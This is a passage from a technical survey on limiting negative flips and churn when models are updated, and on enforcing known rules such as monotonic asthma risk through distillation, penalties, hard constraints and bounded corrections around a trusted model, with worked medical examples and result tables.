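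Their framework can also require the new model to be right on a set share of especially embarrassing cases. If these are the cases the trusted model gets right and the share is 100%, this is the subsumption constraint. Goh and colleagues warn that such constraints can leave the problem without a solution. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) allows a constraint on the ratio of wins to losses against the old model, which is 90/40, or 2.25, in the 1,000-case example. If the ratio is above $c$, the update is worthwhile even if a negative flip is $c$ times as bad as a positive flip is good. However, a model that meets this constraint on the training cases may violate it on new ones.

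### Training towards the old model's outputs

Constrained training is complicated, and Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that a simpler method can lead to the same model. *Distillation* trains one model partly on the probabilities that another model gives. Let $y$ be 1 if the outcome is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let $p_t(x)$ be the old model's probability of "yes". The new model is trained with the usual logarithmic loss, but on the target

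$$\lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, p_t(x)$$

If a patient died and the old model had put the risk at 30%, then with $\lambda = 0.6$ the target is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 instead of 1.

In the proof, churn is the distance between the two models' probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the true probability of "yes", the most accurate model within a given churn limit is $\lambda p(x) + (1-\lambda)p_t(x)$ for some $\lambda$. A flexible enough model trained on the mixed targets with enough data learns exactly this function. Developers don't know the right $\lambda$ in advance, so they try several values and keep one that gives acceptable churn.

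Jiang and colleagues trained old models on 1,000 cases and new ones on those cases plus 1,000 more, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For each method, they report the lowest churn among settings that were at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. Distillation had the lowest churn of eight methods on all twelve tabular datasets. It reduced churn from 6.3% to 4.4% on census data about income, from 18.2% to 9.0% on a dataset about electricity, and from 52.0% to 29.1% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The 52% churn shows how much predictions vary when models learn from so few cases, and developers with far more data may have less to gain.

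### Extra weight on the old model's successes, and ensembles

Yan and colleagues aimed at negative flips in particular. Their simplest method counts a training case $1 + \lambda$ times if the old model got it right, and once otherwise:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}[t(x_i) = y_i]\big)\,\text{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Their main method, *focal distillation*, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for moving away from the old model's scores. An image classifier computes one score for each possible class. If $s_f(x)$ and $s_t(x)$ are the new and old models' lists of scores, the penalty is

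$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{I}[t(x_i) = y_i]\big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_f(x_i) - s_t(x_i) \rVert^2$$

With the usual values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the penalty for differing from the old model is weighted six times as heavily on examples the old model got right. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary distillation.

Another approach uses an *ensemble*, a group of networks whose scores are averaged, in place of each single model. The old and new ensembles each contain sixteen networks, trained with the ordinary loss from different starting weights. Averaging cancels much of the chance variation between networks, so two ensembles disagree less than two single networks do.

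The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Yan and colleagues report the errors and the negative flips. The positive flips can be calculated from these, because the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips.

| Replacement | Method | New model's error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, retrained | Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
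| Same design, retrained | Extra weight | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Same design, retrained | Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% | 3.02% |
| Same design, retrained | Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Same design, retrained | Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |
| Larger network | Ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Larger network | Extra weight | 24.41% | 3.78% | 9.61% |
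| Larger network | Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |
| Larger network | Ensembles | 22.20% | 1.64% | 5.51% |

The old model's error was 30.24%, and the old ensemble's was 26.07%. When the design stayed the same, focal distillation removed more than half of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. But it also removed two thirds of the positive flips, so the new model was mostly a closer copy of the old one. With the larger network, it prevented negative flips on about 2.0% of the images and positive flips on about 2.7%, which is worthwhile only if a negative flip matters at least 1.35 times as much as a positive one.

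The trade-off between negative flips and overall error is worse when the old model is weak. In another experiment, the old network was trained on half of the data, and the new one was larger and trained on all of it. Focal distillation cut negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the new model's error from 23.8% to 27.9%.

Extra weight worked surprisingly well with the larger network, lowering both the error and the negative flips. But it is unreliable, since on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, it raised negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1% and the error from 41.1% to 45.5%. Ensembles had the fewest negative flips in both parts of the table, but they need sixteen times the computing power for each prediction, and the old model must be an ensemble too.

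### Later work on image classifiers

*ELODI* (2022) aims to get the benefit of ensembles with only the compute needed to run a single network. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a version of ELODI in which one network learns to match the scores produced by eight newly trained networks and the old one.

Ricci and colleagues study updates that add new classes, such as when a hospital wants a classifier to recognise more diseases. The updated model can wrongly assign a new class to images that the old model classified correctly. To reduce these errors, their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training. The network then needs less evidence to choose a new class correctly, but must learn stronger evidence for the old ones. Removing the bonus after training leaves the old classes with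 wider margins. The method also uses two focal distillation penalties, one towards the old model and one towards a new model trained in the ordinary way on all the classes.

In their ImageNet test, the old model knew 500 classes and the new one had to learn all 1,000. The two halves have equal numbers of test images, so the error on the new classes follows from the other two error rates:

| Method | Negative flips | Error on old classes | Error on all classes | Error on new classes |
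|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% | 37.4% |
| Focal distillation | 7.55% | 27.98% | 34.70% | 41.4% |
| ELODI | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% | 37.0% |
| Ricci and colleagues | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% | 40.8% |

The newest method has a third fewer negative flips than ordinary training and about the same overall error. However, it makes more errors on the new classes. The negative flip rate does not count these errors because the old model never had to recognise those classes. ELODI prevents fewer negative flips than the newest method, but it improves on ordinary training in every column.

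### New versions of language models

Updates to language models also introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions in four families of open models, the newest from April 2025 and all small by current standards. Each of five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one programming benchmark, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, at least 8% in every update. On one general-knowledge question, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

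Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that would identify such errors while the model is in use. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, low confidence from the new model predicted these errors well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. But users do not know which questions those are, and over all questions the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. No other sign worked well across all tasks and updates.

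*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reduces negative flips by taking a new model already adapted to a task and training it further on the same text. The loss pulls the model being trained towards the probabilities of the new model it started from where it predicts the next word piece correctly, and towards the old model's where it is wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a language-understanding task, and the paper reports that the resulting model kept the overall gain in performance. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions another remedy from earlier research, averaging the old and new models' weights.

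The strict constraint also appears in this field. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), researchers in 2021 framed updating a language model as a problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero, or at most a fixed number, and then relaxed that constraint by training with a distillation term. The 2026 paper applies the same kind of limit when a model learns to decline questions it cannot answer, so that it does not also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

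These methods need access to the model, which most users of commercial chatbots lack, and the provider may change a model without saying so. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day for a month. When Mistral changed its interface, its chatbot's judgements shifted abruptly. For five of the eight quantities measured, every daily value after the change fell outside the range of the earlier values. Because these political judgements have no correct answers, the shift resembles churn rather than negative flips.

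Evidence of new errors in commercial models is weaker. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, but this was a small manual check and the difference could be due to chance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that errors on a fixed set of rule-based questions changed within weeks without an announced new version, although differences in the test set-up may explain part of the change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises users to stay on a fixed version where the provider allows it and to rerun their own tests after every update.

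### Whether such training preserves old mistakes

A new model that has to stay close to an old one may repeat its mistakes. A churn limit counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes alike. If developers lowered the limit in the 1,000-case example from 13% to 8%, the new model could disagree with the old one in only 80 cases instead of 130. Only 40 of the 130 disagreements are negative flips, so removing 50 would undo at least ten corrections. Distillation has a similar effect. If a patient died and the old model had put the risk at 10%, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the new model would be trained toward a target of 55% instead of 100%.

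Echterhoff and colleagues defend letting a new model repeat some of the old model's mistakes. Users may have found ways to cope with those mistakes, so a familiar wrong answer can be less disruptive than an unfamiliar one. This is a weak reason in high-stakes prediction, unless users actually catch the familiar errors.

Giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right avoids the problem, because it never rewards a wrong answer. Suppose each of these cases counts $c$ times, and the old model predicts "no" for a group whose true chance of "yes" is $p$. Predicting "yes" then gives a lower weighted loss when $p > c(1-p)$, or equivalently when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, the threshold derived earlier for departing from a trusted model. In theory, this is the right loss for someone who regards negative flips as $c$ times as bad as other errors. In practice, Yan and colleagues found it hard to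 choose a weight that was large enough to matter without making the network memorise its training cases. The weights also distort probabilities. If the old model predicts "yes" for a group whose true risk is 70%, and the cases it got right count double, the new model will learn to predict a risk of about 82%.

Training the new model to copy the old one only where the old one was right has worked poorly. When Yan and colleagues set $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so that the penalty covered only examples the old model got right, negative flips fell only to 5.25% and the error rose to 31.5%. Jiang and colleagues tested an older method, the anchor loss, which uses the old model's probabilities where the old model's answer matched the label and the label alone elsewhere. It left more churn than distillation on all twelve tabular datasets.

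Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to chance in the outcomes. Suppose 100 identical patients each have a true risk of 70%, and the old model predicts exactly 70%. The simplest form of the anchor loss sets a target of 70% for the 70 patients with the outcome "yes" and 0% for the other 30. The average target is 49%, so the new model learns to predict "no" for the whole group, even though the old model's estimate was correct.

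Developers can avoid this problem by applying the distillation penalty to every case inside the region of reliability and to none outside it. The new model can then correct the trusted model where that model is known to be weak. The region depends only on a case's inputs, so selecting cases this way does not favour one outcome over another and does not cause the distortion in the anchor loss. None of these experiments tested this approach, and nearly all of them replaced one complex model with another.

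Unlike the subsumption constraint, distillation can also pass on knowledge that the records contradict. Suppose the doctors' rule puts the risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma at 25%, but 5% of those patients in the records died. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new model learns a risk of about 15%.

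## Training a model to follow a known rule through a penalty

Developers can also use doctors' knowledge about asthma to set a rule before training that asthma never lowers the predicted risk when everything else is equal. They can check this rule by switching the asthma input on and off. The check doesn't require a known outcome, so it works for patients who are still in hospital and even for invented ones. The subsumption constraint, by contrast, applies only to cases with a recorded outcome.

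Such a rule can come from a trusted model. For example, a points score that adds points for each of six findings implies that none of them lowers the risk. Developers can keep that rule even at a hospital where the score's risk percentages are no longer accurate.

### The rule as a second term in the loss

The usual method adds a penalty for breaking the rule to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i) \; + \; \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v(f, u_j)$$

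The first term is the task loss on the labelled cases. In the second, $u_1, \dots, u_m$ are the cases on which developers check the rule, $v$ measures how badly the model breaks it, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a breach matters. For the asthma rule,

$$v(f, u) = \max\{0,\; f(u \text{ without asthma}) - f(u \text{ with asthma})\}$$

If the model gives a patient a risk of 11% without asthma and 5% with it, $v$ is 0.06. If the risk with asthma is 11% or more, $v$ is zero. *SEANN* (2025) uses a penalty to bring published epidemiological findings into a neural network. It also cites an earlier network for lakes that had to follow the relationship between water temperature, depth and density.

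A small example shows what the weight does. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died in the records, and that the model gives similar patients without asthma a risk of 11%. Keep the 11% fixed, and let $p$ be the predicted risk for the patients with asthma. With squared error as the task loss, training minimises

$$(p - 0.05)^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\; 0.11 - p\}$$

apart from a constant. The solution is $p = 0.05 + \lambda/2$ until it reaches 0.11, where it stays. Some developers square the breach instead, which gives $p = (0.05 + 0.11\lambda)/(1 + \lambda)$.

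| Weight $\lambda$ | Predicted risk, penalty on the breach | Predicted risk, penalty on the squared breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.04 | 7% | 5.2% |
| 0.12 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% |
| 9 | 11% | 10.4% |
| 99 | 11% | 10.9% |

The squared penalty never fully enforces the rule, because its effect on the model weakens as the violation shrinks, while fitting the records still pushes the model toward breaking the rule. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) states more generally that a linear penalty can be exact if its weight is large enough, whereas a squared one usually becomes exact only as the weight goes to infinity.

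Neither penalty raises the prediction above 11%. The rule stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't specify how dangerous asthma is for a patient sent home.

### Choosing the weight

Developers usually try several weights for the penalty and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. In the asthma example, they would choose a weight of zero, because the held-out records show the same 5% death rate. When a rule is meant to correct the records, developers have to choose the weight by how well the model obeys the rule, and accept an apparent loss of accuracy.

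*Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) describes an early driving example of the same conflict between rule and data. The researchers generated records of a car that took each wrong action 10% of the time, including steering left off the road from the left lane. A network trained on these records gave that turn a probability of about 0.1. Adding a penalty on such turns, with a weight of 1, reduced the probability to 0.0093, which is still nearly one in a hundred. A larger weight would lower it further, but in their experiments with a driving simulator, too large a weight made training worse.

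It is also hard to know in advance what a given weight will achieve. A hospital can decide that at most one patient in a thousand may receive a prediction that breaks the rule, but it has no way of translating this into a value of $\lambda$. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which developers wanted at least half of a network's weights to be zero, and needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty. They recommend stating the permitted level $\epsilon$ and letting the penalty weight adapt during training. If $V$ is the current average breach, each step updates the weight by

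$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V - \epsilon)\}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight grows while the model exceeds the permitted level and shrinks once the model is safely within it. A weight that adapts in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The adaptive method did so for 15 of 20 step sizes. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the requirement by the smallest margin. But their fixed penalty kept rewarding a higher average even above 70%. A penalty on the shortfall alone, like the one in the asthma example, would have no effect above 70%, so the comparison probably makes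 penalties look harder to tune than they are. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences that people are willing to trade against accuracy. They object to using a fixed penalty for a requirement that is not negotiable, because anyone can then relax the requirement by lowering a number that looks like a technical setting.

### DeepCTRL and a weight that users can change

In 2021, a group at Google proposed postponing the choice until the model is in use. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, call their method DeepCTRL. It passes each case through two small networks, a rule encoder and a data encoder, which turn the inputs into two lists of numbers, $z_r$ and $z_d$. A mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 scales them, and a third network computes the prediction from the combined list

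$$z = [\,\alpha z_r,\; (1-\alpha) z_d\,]$$

The same $\alpha$ weights the two parts of the loss:

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ratio of the rule loss to the task loss before training, which keeps the larger loss from dominating. For each small batch of cases, a new $\alpha$ is drawn at random from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution. When $\alpha$ is near 1, the prediction depends mostly on the rule encoder and the loss mostly on the rule. When it is near 0, the prediction depends mostly on the data encoder and the loss mostly on the task. About 81% of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so each encoder is trained on many batches where its own loss dominates. After training, users set $\alpha$ themselves and can change it without retraining.

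In the first experiment, the models predicted the motion of a simulated double pendulum with friction, a tenth of a second ahead. Friction makes the pendulum's energy fall, so the penalty was any rise in energy between the current state and the predicted one. Seo and colleagues chose settings that satisfied the rule on more than 90% of the validation cases, a separate set used for tuning. On test cases from the same simulation, DeepCTRL satisfied the rule 80.2% of the time, and a network with an ordinary fixed penalty did so 71.6% of the time. A method with Lagrange multipliers, tuned to satisfy the rule as often as possible, did so only 50% of the time, so adapting the penalty's weight is not reliably better than fixing it. DeepCTRL also had a lower prediction error than a network trained without the rule, whatever the value of $\alpha$. On the validation cases, its error was lowest at $\alpha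 = 0.2$, where only about 60% of its predictions obeyed the rule.

In the retail experiment, the rule was that a higher price reduces weekly sales. To penalise breaches, the researchers raised the price of an item by a random amount of up to 10% and checked whether the predicted sales rose. The rule is true of only some goods. DeepCTRL predicted sales better than a network without the rule for items whose prices and sales had a correlation below −0.2 or −0.3. It did slightly worse for the group with correlations below −0.1, which included items that follow the rule only weakly, with an average error of 0.042 against 0.041. When the researchers trained both models on the −0.2 group and applied them to the −0.1 group, the errors were 0.045 for DeepCTRL and 0.05 for the other network. They achieved the DeepCTRL result by lowering $\alpha$ to suit the new items, which in practice requires some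 labelled cases from the new group. For items whose sales tended to rise with price, the best $\alpha$ was 0.

The heart disease experiment is the closest to the asthma problem. The rule was that higher systolic blood pressure raises the predicted risk. The researchers built a training set in which 70% of the patients were exceptions, with low pressure and heart disease or high pressure and no disease. On other patients from the same mixture, the network without the rule did better than DeepCTRL at every value of $\alpha$. The researchers then tested the trained DeepCTRL model on a group in which 77% of patients fitted the usual pattern, and its error fell steadily as they raised $\alpha$ to 1. When only 40% fitted the pattern, the error was lowest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.5. They report these errors as curves and give no accuracy or rule-satisfaction figures. The mixtures are artificial,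 but they show how a correct rule can look useless in an ordinary held-out test and still help on the patients a hospital will see.

### Why some violations remain

In the pendulum experiment, rule satisfaction dropped by about ten percentage points from validation to test cases. Scher, Geiger and colleagues (2023) object more generally in *A conceptual model for leaving the data-centric approach in machine learning* that if a law is imposed only through the loss, there is "no guarantee that it is obeyed".

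Wiedemann and colleagues measured how often networks still break a rule after being trained with a penalty for breaking it. They fitted small networks to 100 noisy points under the rule that the fitted curve must never fall, although the true curve dipped slightly in the middle. The penalty checked the slope at 200 points during training, and the researchers then tested it at 10,000. The curve fell at 24% of the test points without the penalty and at 0.6% with it, but only 2 of 100 training runs with the penalty produced a curve with no violations. The penalty also raised the average error on the training points from 0.078 to 0.092, though some of that increase is unavoidable when the data contradict the rule.

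They identify two causes of the remaining violations. Once the model obeys the rule at every checked point, the penalty is zero and no longer influences training, so the next steps towards a better fit can bring violations back. The model can also obey the rule at the checked points and break it between them. When the test used a network that could fit more rapid wiggles, the penalty reached zero while the curve was still falling between the checked points.

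The second problem gets worse as inputs are added, because the same number of checks must cover a much larger space. In a related test that required the fitted surface to be convex (curving upwards in every direction), the penalty left violations in every run with two inputs, and with three inputs the worst violation was about ten times as large. Wiedemann and colleagues propose training a second network alongside the first. The second network's outputs always satisfy the rule, and training keeps pulling the first network towards them even after the violations have disappeared. This method removed every measured violation in all 100 runs of the one-input test, but with four or five inputs it also left violations in every run.

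How much this matters depends on the size of the violations. In the one-input test, the steepest fall had an average slope of 1.2 without a penalty and about 0.0003 with one. A doctor would hardly care about such a small dip in a risk curve. In option pricing, which Wiedemann and colleagues also study, even a slight inconsistency between prices is a significant problem for the models that use them. Developers need a model that cannot break the rule when no violation is acceptable.

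The check needs no outcomes, so testers can easily measure how often the model still violates the rule. A hospital could run the asthma check on 3,000 past patients whose records were not used in training. If it found no violations, the true violation rate among similar patients would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same $3/n$ calculation as before.

### What clinicians expected about prostate cancer

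In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) asked doctors for the rules and then checked whether an accurate model followed them. They used American records of 85,432 men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The task was to predict from 23 inputs whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were.

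The researchers sent a survey to five clinicians, asking how an increase in each input would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the inputs on which a majority agreed and discussed them with a senior clinician on the team. This left nine inputs that should only ever lower survival:

- age and the number of other illnesses
- four measures of the cancer's stage, including the T stage, which describes the original tumour
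- the level of PSA, a protein in the blood
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

Vallon and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees. To see how the model used the T stage, they set every test patient to the same stage, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each stage. The average should have fallen from one stage to the next, but in a model trained on 68,345 patients, it went up and down. The same problem appeared with the PSA level and the secondary Gleason pattern, in ranges with many patients as well as those with few. They could not establish the cause, but noise and the selection of patients are both possible.

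They corrected the model with an XGBoost option that forces predictions to move in one direction as an input rises, which is a hard constraint rather than a penalty. The corrected model's average predicted survival fell or stayed level with each increase in the three inputs, and its AUC was still 0.77. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved the AUC with 100 or 200 training patients and made no visible difference with more. The constrained and unconstrained models' predictions grew more alike as the training sets got larger, but they still differed.

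To test whether any constraint would have been equally harmless, the researchers reversed all nine rules, so that predicted survival could only rise with age, stage and the other factors. The model then performed significantly worse at every training size. The clinicians' rules had fitted the data well enough not to reduce performance.

Whether doctors would prefer the constrained model is less clear. Six clinicians each reviewed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two charts, one per model, of the five inputs that most influenced the prediction, and chose the better chart without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model's chart 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two models' explanations differed more ($p = 0.031$). Each chart covers only one patient, so the charts may be a poor way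 to notice that a model gets the effect of tumour stage wrong.

Because the AUC was the same, the corrected model is preferable only if the clinicians are right about the nine inputs. Few people would doubt them about age and tumour stage. But as with asthma, a pattern that contradicts medical knowledge may still describe the records correctly.

### Constraining the average effect of one input

The averages that exposed the fault in the prostate model can also serve as the target of a penalty. Statisticians call them the *partial dependence* of a model on an input. If $f$ is the model, $v$ a value of the chosen input, and $x_i^{\text{rest}}$ the other inputs of case $i$, then

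$$PD(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v,\; x_i^{\text{rest}})$$

In July 2026, a method appeared for cases where experts know the shape of this curve as well as its direction. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, write the expected curve as a formula $h$ and train the network on

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{task loss} \; + \; \lambda\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(PD(v_j) - h(v_j)\big)^2$$

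The strength of concrete, for example, grows roughly with the logarithm of its age, so $h(\text{age}) = a \ln(\text{age}) + b$. Experts don't have to supply $a$ and $b$, because the method estimates them. It first fits $h$ directly to the measured strengths and trains the network towards that curve for a while. It then refits $a$ and $b$ to the network's current partial dependence, and continues to alternate between training and refitting. Claes and colleagues try weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data.

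They also vary the values $v_j$ at which the penalty applies, using either the values in the training data or evenly spaced values across the input's whole possible range, including parts without data.

On a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, with 25 to 100 used for training, the penalty reduced the error, especially when training data were scarce. The choice of $v_j$ mattered far more when the researchers trained on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older concrete. Evenly spaced values gave a far lower error than no penalty, close to that of networks trained on concrete of all ages. Values from the training data helped a little at best and sometimes increased the error, because they left the curve unconstrained beyond 15 days. A dataset on the acidity of lakes and rivers gave similar results when the test sites were more alkaline than the training sites. In one artificial problem,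 networks with the penalty did about as well with 50 training cases as ordinary networks did with 300. When the known effect was a straight line, the penalty made little difference within the range of the training data, because ordinary networks learned the effect anyway.

An average can hide opposite effects in different groups. If asthma lowers a network's predicted risk by 4 percentage points for young patients and raises it by 6 for old ones, and half the patients are young, the average effect is an increase of 1 point. The network would satisfy a rule that asthma raises the risk on average. Claes and colleagues suggest that future work constrain the curves of individual cases. A penalty on each patient, like $v$ above, already does this for the asthma rule. Partial dependence is also slow to compute because each value $v_j$ requires a prediction for every case in the average, but a random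 sample of cases gives a reasonable estimate.

### When the rule is wrong

A wrong rule biases a model's predictions, by an amount that depends on how wrong the rule is and how much data there is to correct it. Claes and colleagues replaced the logarithm for concrete with a square root, which also rises ever more slowly but flattens less. When training and test samples covered the same ages, the penalty no longer reduced the error. When the test samples were older than the training samples, the square root helped almost as much as the logarithm, because the networks' predictions for old concrete were so poor without a rule that a roughly correct curve improved them greatly.

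*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) tests landmarks, which are pieces of knowledge that link typical inputs to approximate outputs. The researchers deleted landmarks at random, moved their inputs or shifted their outputs, and compared the resulting models with one trained only on data from part of the range. The models with damaged landmarks performed better in 35 of 36 conditions. Shifting the outputs did the most harm. The largest shift made performance 19.36% worse on average than with correct landmarks, compared with 4.91% for the largest displacement of the inputs. These errors were random and independent and averaged zero, so they could partly cancel out. In the prostate study, the reversed rules were all wrong in the same direction, and the model would have performed better without any rules.

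With a soft constraint, the data may outweigh a bad rule, and in the retail experiment users could reduce the rule's strength to zero when it did not apply. This works only where there are outcomes to compare with the predictions. Evenly spaced penalties have their largest effect where there are no outcomes, so no data there would correct a badly wrong curve, and an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the error.

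The training loss may not reveal a wrong rule either. Physics-informed networks learn to satisfy an equation that developers write into the loss. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that a network given a wrong coefficient solves the wrong equation, and can have a lower loss than a network given the right one. The paper describes a check that estimates the coefficient a finished network has learned. On an equation from fluid dynamics, the check flagged every coefficient that was wrong by 2% or more, and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks.

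## Building a model that cannot break the rule

A hard constraint holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested. Let $A$ be the region and $C(x)$ the set of outputs that the rule allows for case $x$. The finished model $f$ must then satisfy

$$f(x) \in C(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in A$$

The asthma rule differs slightly because it compares two predictions for the same patient, but it must also hold for every patient. When the inputs include quantities such as blood pressure, testing cannot guarantee that the model meets either requirement, because there are too many possible patients to check. The guarantee has to come from how developers build the model or from a proof.

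### Guarantees and low violation rates

A model that obeys a rule in every test case may still break it on inputs close to the ones tested. Goyal and colleagues measured this for neural networks trained with a penalty. They counted the predictions that obeyed each rule, then used a verification program to look for a violation near each case, letting every input move by up to a tenth of its range.

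| Task | Rule | Predictions that obeyed it | Cases with a violation nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | Total below income, going out below 5% of income | 93.5% | 97% |
| Music genre | A Beatles song is rock or pop | 99.97% | 29% or 42%, depending on the penalty |
| Loans | Refuse applicants with a low salary and no credit history | 100% | 0.2% |

Some of these nearby inputs may never occur in practice, but a user who saw only the 99.97% figure could not have known how many there were.

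### Staying within a band around the trusted model

When the trusted model $t$ predicts a number, developers can let a complex model adjust that number by a limited amount:

$$f(x) = t(x) + \varepsilon \tanh(h(x))$$

Here $h$ is any network, and the function tanh turns its output into a number between −1 and 1. Whatever $h$ has learned, $f(x)$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of $t(x)$. If $y$ is the true value, then

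$$|f(x) - y| \le |f(x) - t(x)| + |t(x) - y| \le \varepsilon + |t(x) - y|$$

The complex model's error can therefore exceed the trusted model's by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for each case separately, even for patients unlike any in the training data. By the same reasoning, the complex model can reduce the trusted model's error by at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose an established formula recommends 40 mg of a drug and $\varepsilon$ is 5 mg. The complex model can then recommend any dose from 35 to 45 mg.

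| True need | Trusted model's error | Complex model's smallest possible error | Complex model's largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 0 mg | 0 mg | 5 mg |
| 44 mg | 4 mg | 0 mg | 9 mg |
| 52 mg | 12 mg | 7 mg | 17 mg |

A patient who needs 52 mg will get at most 45 mg, even if the network correctly predicts the higher dose. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 12 mg would allow the right dose, but it would also let the network recommend 28 mg for a patient who needs 40 mg. A sensible $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that doctors would consider harmless, because the network may change the dose in the wrong direction.

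If tests show that the formula is within 3 mg of the true need for 95% of patients in its region of reliability, the complex model is within 8 mg for at least 95% of them. Developers can also vary $\varepsilon$, using a narrow band inside the region and a wider one outside.

Keeping the complex model's predicted risk within $\varepsilon$ of the trusted model's also limits negative flips. Suppose a hospital admits patients with a predicted risk above 10%, and $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points. The complex model can reverse the trusted model's decision only for patients whom the trusted model puts between 8% and 12%. If 6% of patients fall in that range, the negative flip rate cannot exceed 6%. The hospital can calculate this limit without knowing any outcomes.

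In *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility*, Zhao and Qiao (2026) use a band to forecast how much eight stock indices will fluctuate. Their trusted model is a weighted sum of an index's recent daily, weekly and monthly volatility. They fit this model, freeze it, and then train a network to correct it using information from the other markets. One trading date ahead, the corrected forecasts had an average squared error 1.70% lower than the simple model's. The error was 1.13% lower 22 dates ahead and about equal five dates ahead.

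The gains are small, but the results varied little between training runs. When Zhao and Qiao trained the network from five random seeds, the standard deviation of its one-date error was 0.00057, compared with 0.0126 and 0.0373 for two other networks. Those networks also contained the simple model, but training could change its weights. They differed in other ways too, so the band may not fully explain the smaller variation.

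*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to robotics, adding a bounded correction to each action of a frozen robot controller. In eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, this raised success rates to near-perfect levels in most cases. Choosing the right bound could be crucial in tasks that needed precision. The bound applies to each action separately, so after many actions the robot may be far from where the original controller would have taken it. A drug dose that depends on the patient's response to earlier doses could drift in the same way.

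A band adds almost no computation, and $h$ can be of any size. If a complex model was built without a band, testers can search for its largest deviation from the trusted model. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends searching all conceivable inputs, including a body temperature of 27°C. It shows how to find the exact maximum for decision trees and additive models and how to bound it for large collections of trees, but leaves methods tailored to neural networks to later work. It also warns that a large deviation may be justified, as it would be for the patient who needs 52 mg.

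### Predictions that never fall as a risk factor rises

A model is *monotonic* in input $i$ if raising that input, with all others fixed, never lowers the prediction:

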